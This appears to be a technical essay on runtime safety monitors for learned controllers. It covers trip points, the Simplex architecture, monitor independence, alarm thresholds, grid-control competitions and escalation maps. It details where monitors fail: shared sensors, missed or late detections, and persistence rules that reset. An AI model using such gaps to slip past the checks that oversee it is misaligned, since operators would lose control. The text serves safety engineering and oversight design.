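The driving-safety monitor worked as designed but was irrelevant to these faults. The monitor in the third row measured the right thing and intervened constantly, yet it saved no trips on balance because it often reacted when the trip was already in trouble. Only prediction helped, though two in five faults still went undetected.

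A monitor that only counts harm in a city after it has happened alerts engineers too late to prevent that harm. A water tank's software could instead use the present depth and the usual evening demand to estimate when the highest taps will run dry. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, but an engineer can act on it in the afternoon, before the taps run dry.

### The trip point and the recoverable region

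The tank's fallback against flooding is a valve that automatically shuts the inlet. The software must order the valve to close when the water reaches a set depth, called the trip point. This depth follows from four numbers: the water can rise by at most 0.05 m a minute, sensing takes 1 minute, closing the valve takes 5 minutes, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m.

Trip point = limit − fastest rise × (sensing time + closing time) − sensor error

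= 10.0 − 0.05 × (1 + 5) − 0.1 = 9.6 m

In the worst case, the sensor reads 9.6 m when the water is at 9.7 m. If the water then rises at its fastest rate for six minutes, it reaches exactly 10.0 m. The calculation is slightly cautious because it assumes full inflow until the valve has closed completely.

With a perfect sensor, the trip point would be 9.7 m. The valve can still prevent a flood at any depth up to 9.7 m, but at 9.9 m it may be too late, even though the pump house is still dry. Let S be the set of safe states. The recoverable region R is the set of states from which the fallback, if it takes over, keeps the system in S from then on. For the tank, S extends to 10.0 m and R only to 9.7 m.

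Most systems are harder to describe than a tank. An inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep balanced upright, needs four numbers for its state, so R is a four-dimensional region that no simple formula describes. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call finding this region a key step in deciding when to switch. Engineers usually settle for a smaller region that they can prove lies inside R.

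Because of that caution, the tank's controller can never use the top 0.4 m. If the operator knows that the storm inlet is shut and the water can rise by only 0.02 m a minute, the trip point moves up to 10.0 − 0.02 × 6 − 0.1 = 9.78 m, and the controller regains 18 cm. Setting the trip point too high is worse than setting it too low. If corrosion has slowed the valve so that it needs 10 minutes to close, the water can reach 9.7 + 0.05 × 11 = 10.25 m, and the pump house floods even though the monitor triggered as designed.

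### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture turns the recoverable region into a general method. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control cycle:

1. The decision module reads the state of the system.
2. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
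3. The decision module predicts the state to which this action would lead.
4. If the predicted state lies inside the recoverable region, the machinery carries out the action.
5. If it lies outside, the backup takes over immediately.

The method is safe because of the order of events in steps 3 to 5. If the system starts inside R, every action that passes the check leads to another state inside R. When an action fails the check, the system has not yet carried it out, so the backup starts from a state it can handle. The system therefore stays safe however bad the proposals are, and the proof requires no assumptions about the high-performance controller. It does require that the prediction is right, that R is recoverable, and that the backup runs on time.

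Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) set out an early form of this design in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The design was first used to test and install new control software on running equipment without endangering the equipment. Sha generalised the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). In a University of Illinois dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine any two algorithms so that the result is as safe as one and has the features of the other.

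*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting to explain what a monitor measures. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program, checks that the output is in order, and uses the slow one if the output is wrong or late. Checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. In control systems, often nobody can determine whether a steering command is correct, but software can check whether the system would remain recoverable afterwards. Sha accepts any command that passes this test, even though it may not be correct.

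Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

Later researchers adapted the design for neural networks. Damare and Roy (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, describe a simulated microgrid (a small local power network) with a neural controller. They derived the switching rule automatically from the proof that the backup was safe, and the microgrid stayed safe even when attackers interfered with the neural controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, checked safety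 during operation instead of requiring the backup to be verified beforehand. This allows a more capable backup but requires more computation at run time.

### Two tests on real machines

The proof depends on a correct prediction. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show how much can go wrong with that prediction. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path, and every 50 milliseconds the decision module predicted where the proposed action would take it. The researchers deliberately caused faults, for example by reversing the steering for three seconds.

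Looking one step ahead was enough in 4,000 runs of an idealised simulation, where the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m, but the same lookahead failed badly on the physical robot. The table covers nine combinations of backup and path curvature.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation | Combinations that broke the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
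| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The mathematics was sound, but the model left out wheel slip, motor delays and other features of a real robot. A longer look-ahead compensates by making the decision module switch earlier, but this leaves the robot less room to manoeuvre. With 15 steps, about a third of the permitted metre goes unused. The researchers chose the number of steps by trial, so the physical robot's safety depends more on testing than on the proof.

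Jäger and colleagues regained some of the lost room in two ways. They computed the recoverable region for the curvature of the path ahead instead of for every possible curve, much as the tank's operator can allow for a closed storm inlet. They also used two backups, a slower one with a larger recoverable region and a faster one that finished the recovery sooner. In the idealised simulation, the pair let the main controller drift 0.44 m on average before the switch, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 m for the single backups. But on the real robot, the pair was responsible for both violations at 10 steps.

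A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, well under the 50 available. In three final runs on an urban track, with a neural network controlling the robot and a look-ahead of 12 steps, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes one monitor built from theory and another built from measurements. The monitor for an inverted pendulum computed xᵀPx, where x holds the pendulum's four state variables and P is a precomputed matrix. The result is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. When someone pushed the pole hard, the neural controller began to lose control of it, the monitor triggered, and the backup controller restored the balance.

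This monitor used only the present state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They omitted the prediction because time was short, the estimated region was conservative, and the problem never arose in their experiments. That was reasonable engineering, but without the prediction the monitor lacks the proof that distinguishes Simplex from an ordinary limit switch.

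For a wheeled rover in a corridor, the researchers could not write equations that covered every danger, so they defined zones by distance. As the rover approached an obstacle, the software limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds. The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have stopped the rover repeatedly for no reason.

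### Why the monitor should be independent

If the tank's depth sensor sticks at 9.0 m, the controller keeps pumping. A monitor that reads the same sensor misses the fault, so the overflow goes unnoticed until someone finds water in the pump house. A float switch at 9.6 m with its own wiring is cruder than the sensor, but it would still close the valve because it fails for different reasons.

Suppose the controller misjudges one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, both systems fail in one situation in 100,000. Now suppose half of the controller's errors come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses. Both then fail in about one situation in 2,000, fifty times as often. Improving the monitor's software would hardly change this figure.

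Duplicating a program does not help either, because every copy contains the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automation in critical engineering, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where shared software faults are the main concern as a cause of several safeguards failing at once. The established defence is to design the safeguards differently from one another.

A monitor can be only partly independent of the controller it checks. Nesti and colleagues ran a rover's monitor and neural network in separate virtual machines, and only the network's machine had internet access. A simulated attack that doubled the rover's requested speed therefore did not affect the monitor, and the rover completed its course. But both programs received the same three distances from the same lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, so neither would have detected an obstacle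 that the lidar missed.

Sharing training data is usually a weakness for the same reason. If the records contain no flash flood, a controller and a monitor trained on them may both misjudge the first one. An unfamiliarity monitor is an exception, since it needs the controller's training data to measure how far a new input lies from that data. A disagreement monitor can similarly use the controller's own model, provided the measured outcome comes from another source. Sharing is a weakness when the fault that the monitor should detect could also prevent the monitor from detecting it.

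### The cost of knowing less, and attempts at cooperation

An independent monitor usually has less information than the controller, which leads it to intervene unnecessarily. Bansal and colleagues measured this effect in a driving simulator. They made the learned driving program overlook a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. The strict monitor detected obstacles with lidar and simple geometry, and it could only trigger a full stop. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

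| | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Learned program alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the strict monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a monitor that also receives lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The strict monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for obstacles that posed no threat, because it had no information about lanes. When something stood beside the road, the car abandoned nine trips in ten, which would be unacceptable in practice and would tempt an operator to switch the monitor off. The third design takes the lane positions from the learned program. For an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, it only releases the accelerator. Its completed trips still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned program alone.

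According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft forbid this kind of borrowing because an error in the learned program could spread to the monitor. They argue that it is acceptable only if the borrowed information comes from a function that neither feeds into the supervised function nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition, since the program does not use lanes to find obstacles or obstacles to find lanes. An image filter that prepares the data for obstacle detection does not, because one fault in the filter could both disable the detector and mislead the monitor.

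If only obstacle detection fails, the borrowed lane positions are correct and the monitor works as before. The risk increases when lane detection fails too. Suppose a lane error causes an accident with probability 0.3, an overlooked obstacle causes one with probability 0.8 when no monitor is working, and a lane error makes the cooperating monitor fail half the time. With both faults present, the probability of an accident is 0.3 with the strict monitor, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 with the cooperating one, and 0.86 with none. Bansal and colleagues consider the added risk acceptable because the strict monitor never protected against lane errors either.

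This defence is weaker than it looks, because their condition allows the two functions to share a common source. In the experiment, a single neural network detected both lanes and obstacles, using the same camera and lidar. Glare or a fault in an early layer could disable both functions, and the double failure would then no longer be a rare coincidence. The experiments could not measure how often this happens, since they assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles throughout.

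Information can also flow from the monitor to the controller, with much less risk. In a second simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the monitor report the overlooked obstacle to the planning program and request a new plan. The monitor checked that plan like any other and triggered a stop if it was unsafe. The car completed 29 of 39 trips past an obstacle in its own lane, where the strict monitor alone would have stopped it. The monitor remains as independent as before because it still checks everything it receives from the planner.

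*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) had already used the monitor's findings to train the controller. When the neural controller proposed an unsafe action, the backup took over, and the software retrained the network during operation so that it would make fewer such proposals. An operator who finds a strict monitor too disruptive can therefore try feeding its findings back to the controller first, and let the monitor use information from the controller only if that is not enough.

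## Where to set a threshold

In the driving simulator, the strict monitor prevented every collision but also disrupted nine in ten harmless trips. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide how much disruption to accept for a given amount of safety. The threshold for the water tank's overflow valve could be calculated from the speeds of the water and the valve, but most monitors' thresholds can't be calculated this way. For example, no property of a pump determines how unusual the inflow must be before a learned controller should lose control of the pump.

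A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and less work for human reviewers, but the monitor misses more dangers and reports others later.

### A year of checks

In this invented example, the tank's software compares the measured rise in the water with the predicted rise every five minutes. In ordinary conditions the difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Four times a year, a dangerous event such as a jammed outlet makes the water rise an average of 4.73 cm more than predicted, with the same standard deviation. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.09 cm gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of ordinary checks and a 95 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous event at the first check.

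An error rate of 0.1 per cent sounds excellent. But twelve checks an hour make 105,120 a year, and 0.1 per cent of those is about 105 false alarms. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the four real dangers, or 3.8 on average. The share of breaches that are real is therefore

3.8 ÷ (3.8 + 105) ≈ 3.5%

An engineer called at night by an alarm will find nothing wrong about 28 times in 29, because real dangers are rare compared with checks (a low base rate). If there were 400 dangers a year instead of four, 78 per cent of the monitor's alarms at the same threshold would be correct.

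Moving the threshold changes the figures as follows.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Dangers caught at the first check, out of 4 | Share of breaches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 653 | 3.95 | 0.6% |
| 3.09 cm | 105 | 3.80 | 3.5% |
| 3.5 cm | 24 | 3.56 | 13% |
| 4.0 cm | 3 | 3.07 | 48% |

At 4.0 cm, almost half the breaches are real, but the first check misses nearly one danger in four. Some of these misses are only delays, because a danger that lasts will probably cause a breach five or ten minutes later. Whether that is soon enough depends on the fallback. The overflow valve needs six minutes, so a delay of a few minutes could flood the pump house.

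If each review takes two hours, one tank's 109 breaches a year would take an engineer five or six weeks to review. A city with fifty tanks using the same monitor would have about 15 breaches a day.

### Waiting for a second and third breach

A common remedy is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after a set number of consecutive breaches. If the tank's software requires three and the errors at successive checks are independent, the chance of three false breaches in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so the operator can expect one false alarm in about 9,500 years.

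The figure of one false alarm in 9,500 years is unrealistic because errors are rarely independent. A sensor fouled by weeds is still fouled five minutes later, and a storm that makes the predictions inaccurate lasts for hours. Suppose that after one false breach the next check has an 80 per cent chance of another. The 105 false breaches a year then fall into about 21 episodes, averaging five breaches each, and 64 per cent of the episodes (0.8 × 0.8) reach a third breach. The rule therefore leaves about 13 false alarms a year, compared with 21 if every episode raised an alarm.

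Requiring three breaches delays escalation by ten minutes, since the third reading comes ten minutes after the first. It also makes short dangers easier to miss. If a danger lasts for only three checks and each check independently has a 95 per cent chance of registering a breach, all three will register one only 86 per cent of the time.

Persistence rules therefore need an exception for extreme readings. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated power grid whose protection disconnects a line once an overload has lasted more than three consecutive five-minute steps, but immediately if the current exceeds twice the line's limit. A mild overload heats the line slowly, so there is time to wait, whereas a severe one could damage it before the next reading.

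That rule can also miss repeated overloads. Its counter resets to zero whenever the loading drops to 100 per cent or below, so a line that alternates between three steps at 105 per cent and one at 99 per cent never trips, although it is overloaded three quarters of the time.

### Adding up small deviations

Cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, keeps a memory of earlier readings instead of starting again. At each check the software computes

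Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and reports a breach when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Here x is the latest difference between measured and predicted rise. The allowance k is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, so ordinary readings pull the sum down towards zero and a lasting shift pushes it up.

Suppose a partly blocked outlet makes the tank rise 1 cm more than predicted at every check. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, successive readings of 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1, 1.6, 0.7 and 1.5 cm produce sums of 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 3.2, 4.3, 4.5 and 5.5. The last sum exceeds h, so it is a breach, even though the largest single reading is 1.8 cm, well below 3.09 cm.

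If successive errors are independent, these settings cause about 110 false alarms a year, nearly the same as the simple threshold. But CUSUM detects the blocked outlet after about ten checks on average, or 50 minutes. The simple threshold has a 1.8 per cent chance of detecting it at each check, so it takes about 55 checks on average, or more than four and a half hours. The simple threshold is better for the sudden danger of 4.73 cm, which it usually detects in one check, while CUSUM usually needs two. An operator can run both, but will get more false alarms unless each threshold is set slightly higher.

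CUSUM's memory makes it sensitive to small errors in the model as well as to blocked outlets. If the prediction becomes 0.6 cm too low, perhaps because the town has paved a field upstream, the sum gains 0.1 cm per check on average. If the sum is reset after each breach, a false alarm occurs about every two hours. These alarms are tiresome, but they show engineers that the model needs attention.

### A gap between entering and leaving

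Persistence and cumulative sums determine when an alarm starts, while hysteresis determines when it ends by setting a lower threshold for ending it. The gap between the two thresholds has to be wide compared with the noise. Suppose a power line's true loading stays at exactly 92 per cent while its readings scatter independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With a single threshold at 92 per cent, about half of the checks would reverse the previous decision. If the alarm ends only below 88 per cent, ending it requires a reading four standard deviations below the true loading, which happens about three times in 100,000 checks.

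Krame Kadurha and colleagues use this four-point gap in their controller. For each of two lines whose loss would be especially dangerous, the controller rearranges a substation in advance when the line's loading reaches 92 per cent and certain other conditions hold. It restores the old arrangement once the loading has stayed below 88 per cent for two steps, which combines hysteresis with persistence.

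A threshold on the number of alarms can also have hysteresis. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), an IChemE Safety Centre guide for chemical plants and similar sites, defines an "alarm flood" as starting when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five. The guide attributes chattering alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly, to faulty hardware or to missing delays and deadbands. "Deadband" is the industry's word for the gap between the thresholds that switch an alarm on and off.

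A gap prevents repeated alarms but not the first false one. It also keeps the fallback in charge for longer than necessary after a false alarm, so a gap can be too wide as well as too narrow.

### Calibrating on past readings

The figures for the tank assumed a normal distribution. Real readings often have more extreme values than that, particularly those of an unfamiliarity monitor that combines dozens of inputs. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold without assuming any particular distribution:

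1. Collect n monitor readings from ordinary operation that nobody used to train the controller or the monitor.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
3. Sort the readings from smallest to largest.
4. Set the threshold at the reading in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 9,999 readings and α = 0.1 per cent, the position is 9,990, so the threshold is the tenth-largest reading. If a new reading comes from the same conditions as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 10,000.

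The guarantee on false alarms holds only under the same conditions as the readings used to set the threshold. At one check every five minutes, 9,999 readings cover about five weeks. If those weeks were dry, the guarantee does not cover the autumn storms. Even where it holds, it is an average, so all of a year's false alarms could fall on the same few stormy nights, when the engineers are busiest.

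The guarantee also covers only false alarms, because none of the readings come from dangers. An unrecorded kind of flash flood may produce a low reading, and the calculation does not limit the chance of that. To bound missed detections at 5 per cent in the same way, engineers would need at least 19 recorded dangers and would set the threshold at the lowest reading among them. Collecting that many would take almost five years at four dangers a year, and the bound would apply only to further dangers of the same kind. Simulated dangers are quicker to collect, but the guarantee would then apply only to dangers generated by the simulator.

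### How many alarms a person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have long experience of operators with too many alarms. Most of their alarm norms come from two documents, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), an alarm indicates an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a message that requires no response from the operator should not be an alarm.

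The IChemE Safety Centre combines figures for one operator's console from ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and the third edition of EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number of alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

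The guide's reason for the first row is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the measurement recover. exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes similar reasoning from ISA-18.2, which bases its rates on the time to detect, diagnose, respond and verify. It adds that a horn shared by three consoles increases everyone's load, since each operator has to find out whose alarm it is. The IChemE guide derives its targets from large plants with central control rooms and advises other industries, which would include a city's traffic centre, to adjust them.

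Practice is often far from the norms. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. Stauffer's *Make some Alarming Moves* describes a 20-minute sample in which operators acknowledged all eight new alarms, acted on two, and ignored 12 older alarms that were still standing. They had evidently learned that most alarms did not matter, much as the engineer with 28 useless calls in 29 would.

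The norms limit the number of alarms but not the share that are false. An average of one alarm every ten minutes is 52,560 a year. A console could receive the breaches of about 480 monitors like the tank's and still meet the target, even though 96.5 per cent of those breaches would be false. An operator of learned controllers needs a second target, for the share of breaches that are real.

An operator may respond wrongly to a correct alarm. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, typically assumes that a person fails to take the right action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of dangers and the operator handles 90 per cent of those correctly, together they handle 85.5 per cent. Lowering the threshold so that the monitor catches 99 per cent raises the total to about 89 per cent, provided that the extra false alarms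 do not make the operator less reliable. If the monitor stays at 95 per cent and the operator improves to 99 per cent, the total rises to about 94 per cent.

### A competition with an attention budget

RTE took up this problem in its 2021 competition for grid controllers. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's design and results. About 100 participants entered, and the organisers tested their controllers on 24 simulated scenarios of one week each. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for several hours. A scenario ended early if any customers lost power.

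A new feature let a controller warn a human operator when it expected to fail, naming one of three regions of the grid. The simulated operator consisted only of an attention budget, which could not exceed 3 units. Each alarm used 1 unit, and a controller that stayed silent regained 1.5 units a day. A controller could thus send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours for the next. Needless alarms did not directly deduct points, but they used up attention that the controller might need later.

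The organisers considered 35 minutes the ideal warning, enough for an operator to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm within the last 10 minutes was too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead was too vague. The rules gave 100 points for a completed scenario and −200 for a failure without a valid warning. For a failure with a valid warning, the published formula is

100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| ÷ 25) × F

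where F is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if not. The published results fit a slightly different rule, in which the fraction is squared. For example, the winning controller received 42.7 points for a 20-minute warning. The printed formula allows at most 40, whereas the squared version with the wrong region gives 42.7. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

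| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner led by 9.8 points overall, and about 6 of those points came from its alarms. It searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. The runner-up used rules that reacted to overloads more directly, supplemented by a learned model, and it sometimes ran out of its alarm budget. In one scenario it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count, and could not send another.

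The winner's scores imply that only one of its five valid warnings named the right region. At 0.63 alarms a day it sent roughly 80 over the whole test, so an operator would have seen about 16 alarms for each one that preceded a blackout by the right interval. Some of the others may have been reasonable, since the controller might have escaped a real danger. Marot and colleagues also suspect that luck helped in two scenarios, where both controllers used up their budgets at about the ideal moment and would probably have sent later alarms if they could.

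In its three other failures, the winner sent an alarm only 10 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues found that late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed quickly. Lowering a threshold on existing overload does not help when the overload starts only after the line is lost. The monitor would have to calculate beforehand how losing that line would affect the grid.

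### Why better controllers are harder to monitor

Marot and colleagues tested such a calculation with two simpler controllers. The passive one never acted, while the active one simulated many possible actions to find a good one. Both failed in all 24 scenarios, so each had 24 chances to give a valid warning.

| Alarm rule | Passive controller | Active controller |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
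| The same, plus an alarm if simulating the loss of a vulnerable line predicts a large overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The second rule also required a minimum time between these predictive alarms to save attention. It improved the passive controller's result by seven warnings and the active controller's by three.

The rules measure stress on the grid. For a passive controller, stress leads almost directly to a blackout, because nothing relieves it. An active controller resolves much of the stress, so many alarms are needless and use up the budget. Its remaining failures have complicated or sudden causes, which simple rules don't detect. Suppose the grid comes under stress 100 times, and the passive controller fails 80 times but the active one only 10. With the same monitor and threshold, a rule that raised an alarm each time would be right 80 per cent of the time for the passive controller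 and 10 per cent for the active one.

An operator who installs a better controller should therefore set the threshold again, and may need a different monitor. Marot and colleagues suggest learning the alarm from data. This could help, but a good controller rarely fails, so there are few failures to learn from.

### The competitions after 2021

By 2023 the competition had replaced the attention budget with alerts about particular lines. A controller had to raise an alert if it expected to be unable to cope with losing a line in the next hour. The scoring code in Grid2Op (2023), RTE's simulator, weighted operation at 60 per cent, alerts at 25 per cent and renewable energy use at 15 per cent.

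The alert score could decide the result. The French software company Artelys reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that its controller finished first with 64.96 points, ahead of the runner-up's 64.11. It was slightly behind on operation and well behind on renewables, but scored 61.13 on alerts against 48.97. Without the alert score, and with the other weights scaled up, Artelys would have lost by about three points. This is the company's own account, but Krame Kadurha and colleagues attribute the winning entry to another company, La Javaness.

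Later research has concentrated on keeping the grid running. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) notes that every solution since the 2019 competition has used a threshold on line loading, below which the controller does nothing. That threshold determines when the controller acts, not when it calls a person. In the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, 80 per cent of the score was for operation and 20 per cent for low-carbon energy. Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 189 of its 208 final scenarios, but a timely warning in the other 19 would have earned no points. Some interest in warnings remains, as AI4REALNET (2026), a presentation by the project of the same name, lists an alarm function among the tools of its assistant for grid operators.

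Two findings from Krame Kadurha and colleagues are still relevant to warnings. In some failures, the generators could not change their output as the grid required. At the end of those runs, they could lower their combined output by a median of only 79 megawatts, compared with 151 in completed runs. The busiest line's loading showed no comparable difference, so lowering the threshold on line loading would have been the wrong remedy. The measurements come from the end of each run, so they do not establish how early the shortage could have been detected.

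To rank possible actions, the researchers also trained models to predict whether the grid would survive for 3 to 17 hours after an outage. The models scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. Other models may do better, but warning many hours ahead currently looks much harder than warning 35 minutes ahead.

### Who should choose

Any threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Grid2Op includes a reward for training controllers to send alerts, in which the judgement is explicit. After the loss of a line, the default values are:

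| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Controller had sent an alert | −1 | +2 |
| Controller had not | +1 | −10 |

Let p be the probability of a blackout if the line is lost. An alert earns 2p − (1 − p) on average and silence earns −10p + (1 − p), so an alert is better when p is greater than 1/7. In general, if a false alarm costs C and a missed danger costs M, the alert is worthwhile when

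p > C ÷ (C + M)

Here a false alarm scores 2 points worse than silence and a miss scores 12 points worse than a warning, so a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm. For the original tank monitor, where 3.5 per cent of breaches are real, responding to a typical breach makes sense only if a miss is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

The formula is simple when false alarms and missed dangers harm the same people, but often they harm different people. Suppose each false alarm closes the tank's inlet for an hour and leaves the homes on the hill with low water pressure, while each missed danger floods the pump house and cuts off the whole town's water. Raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.5 cm spares the hill about 81 hours of low pressure a year but adds about one missed danger every four years. The change is worthwhile if a missed danger is less than about 340 times as bad as an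 hour of low pressure on the hill, and people on the hill and in the valley may reasonably disagree about whether it is.

Engineers can calculate the table of thresholds but have no special authority to choose a row. The operator's managers are not neutral, because they pay for every call-out but may not be affected by low pressure. A body that answers to both groups, such as a council or a regulator, should choose after hearing from them, much as Mushkani proposes for the Right-to-Override.

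After a flood, councillors will be tempted to demand the lowest threshold on offer, 2.5 cm. At that threshold, engineers would receive 653 false alarms a year from a single tank and would soon stop believing them. The council should therefore see the expected hours of review alongside the expected misses. It should not be able to move a limit set by physics, such as the overflow valve's trip point, so far that the fallback no longer works.

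Much of the conflict disappears if different responses have different thresholds. The software could send an engineer to look at the outlet at 3.09 cm, which would not harm the people on the hill, and close the inlet only at 4 cm.

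## How an escalation map assigns severity levels

Once the tank's software sends an engineer at 3.09 cm and closes the inlet only at 4 cm, it has a small escalation map, in which worse readings trigger more drastic responses. With several monitors, the software also needs a rule for cases where one reading is bad and the others are good.

### The map as a function

For a system with k monitors, the map computes a level ℓ at each time step:

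ℓ = E(m₁, …, mₖ, d₁, …, dₖ)

Here mᵢ is the current reading of monitor i, and dᵢ is how long that monitor has been in breach. The level is a whole number. At 0 the controller runs normally, and each level above 0 has a fallback, a decision-maker, a list of people to notify and a time limit, much like the Right-to-Override's three levels. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires that, before an automated system gets more freedom, every safety property has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for the escalation.

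In the maps below, a higher number means greater severity, but some scales run the other way. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts an American military standard in which 1 is catastrophic and 4 is negligible. Teams that share a control room should agree on which end of the scale is most severe before they share alerts.

### Properties the map needs

An escalation map must assign a level to every possible reading, including a missing one. Software often represents a missing value as "not a number", and in most programming languages the test "is the depth greater than 9.6?" is false for that value, so a tank with a dead sensor looks safe. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) avoids this in a design for AI agents by giving each safety check three outcomes (passed, failed and unknown) and blocking the action unless the check passes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework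 for evaluating AI systems, applies a similar rule to human review. By default, it escalates when reviewers have more signals than they can handle, because "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal".

The severity level must not fall when every reading is at least as bad as before and every breach has lasted at least as long. Otherwise the learned controller could regain control because the system's condition had worsened. A programmer can cause this by accident with a filter that discards any depth above 10.5 m as a sensor error. A depth of 9.7 m then produces the highest level, but 10.6 m produces none. The filter should report a lost sensor instead. With three monitors and 100 values for each, a computer can test the rule within seconds by raising each reading by one step in all million combinations.

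Finally, engineers must set the rule for assigning levels before use and keep every version of it. If they leave the level open, the manager accountable for a breach can decide afterwards that it was minor. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) describes escalation levels with triggers such as "minor subgroup instability", but two reviewers with the same figures could reasonably disagree about what is minor. By contrast, Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes software that classifies the company's data using numbered rule versions, which nobody can edit. To change the rules, engineers write a new version and switch to it in one step. In one review, they replayed an old decision from the stored versions and found exactly why the software had made it.

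### Worst reading, agreement or average

The simplest way to combine monitors is to give each its own level and take the highest. A racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has three checks on its position and speed estimates. Each check can trigger normal driving, reduced speed or an emergency stop, and the car follows the most cautious result. If each monitor's levels have the properties above, the maximum has them too. However, the false alarms of all the monitors add up.

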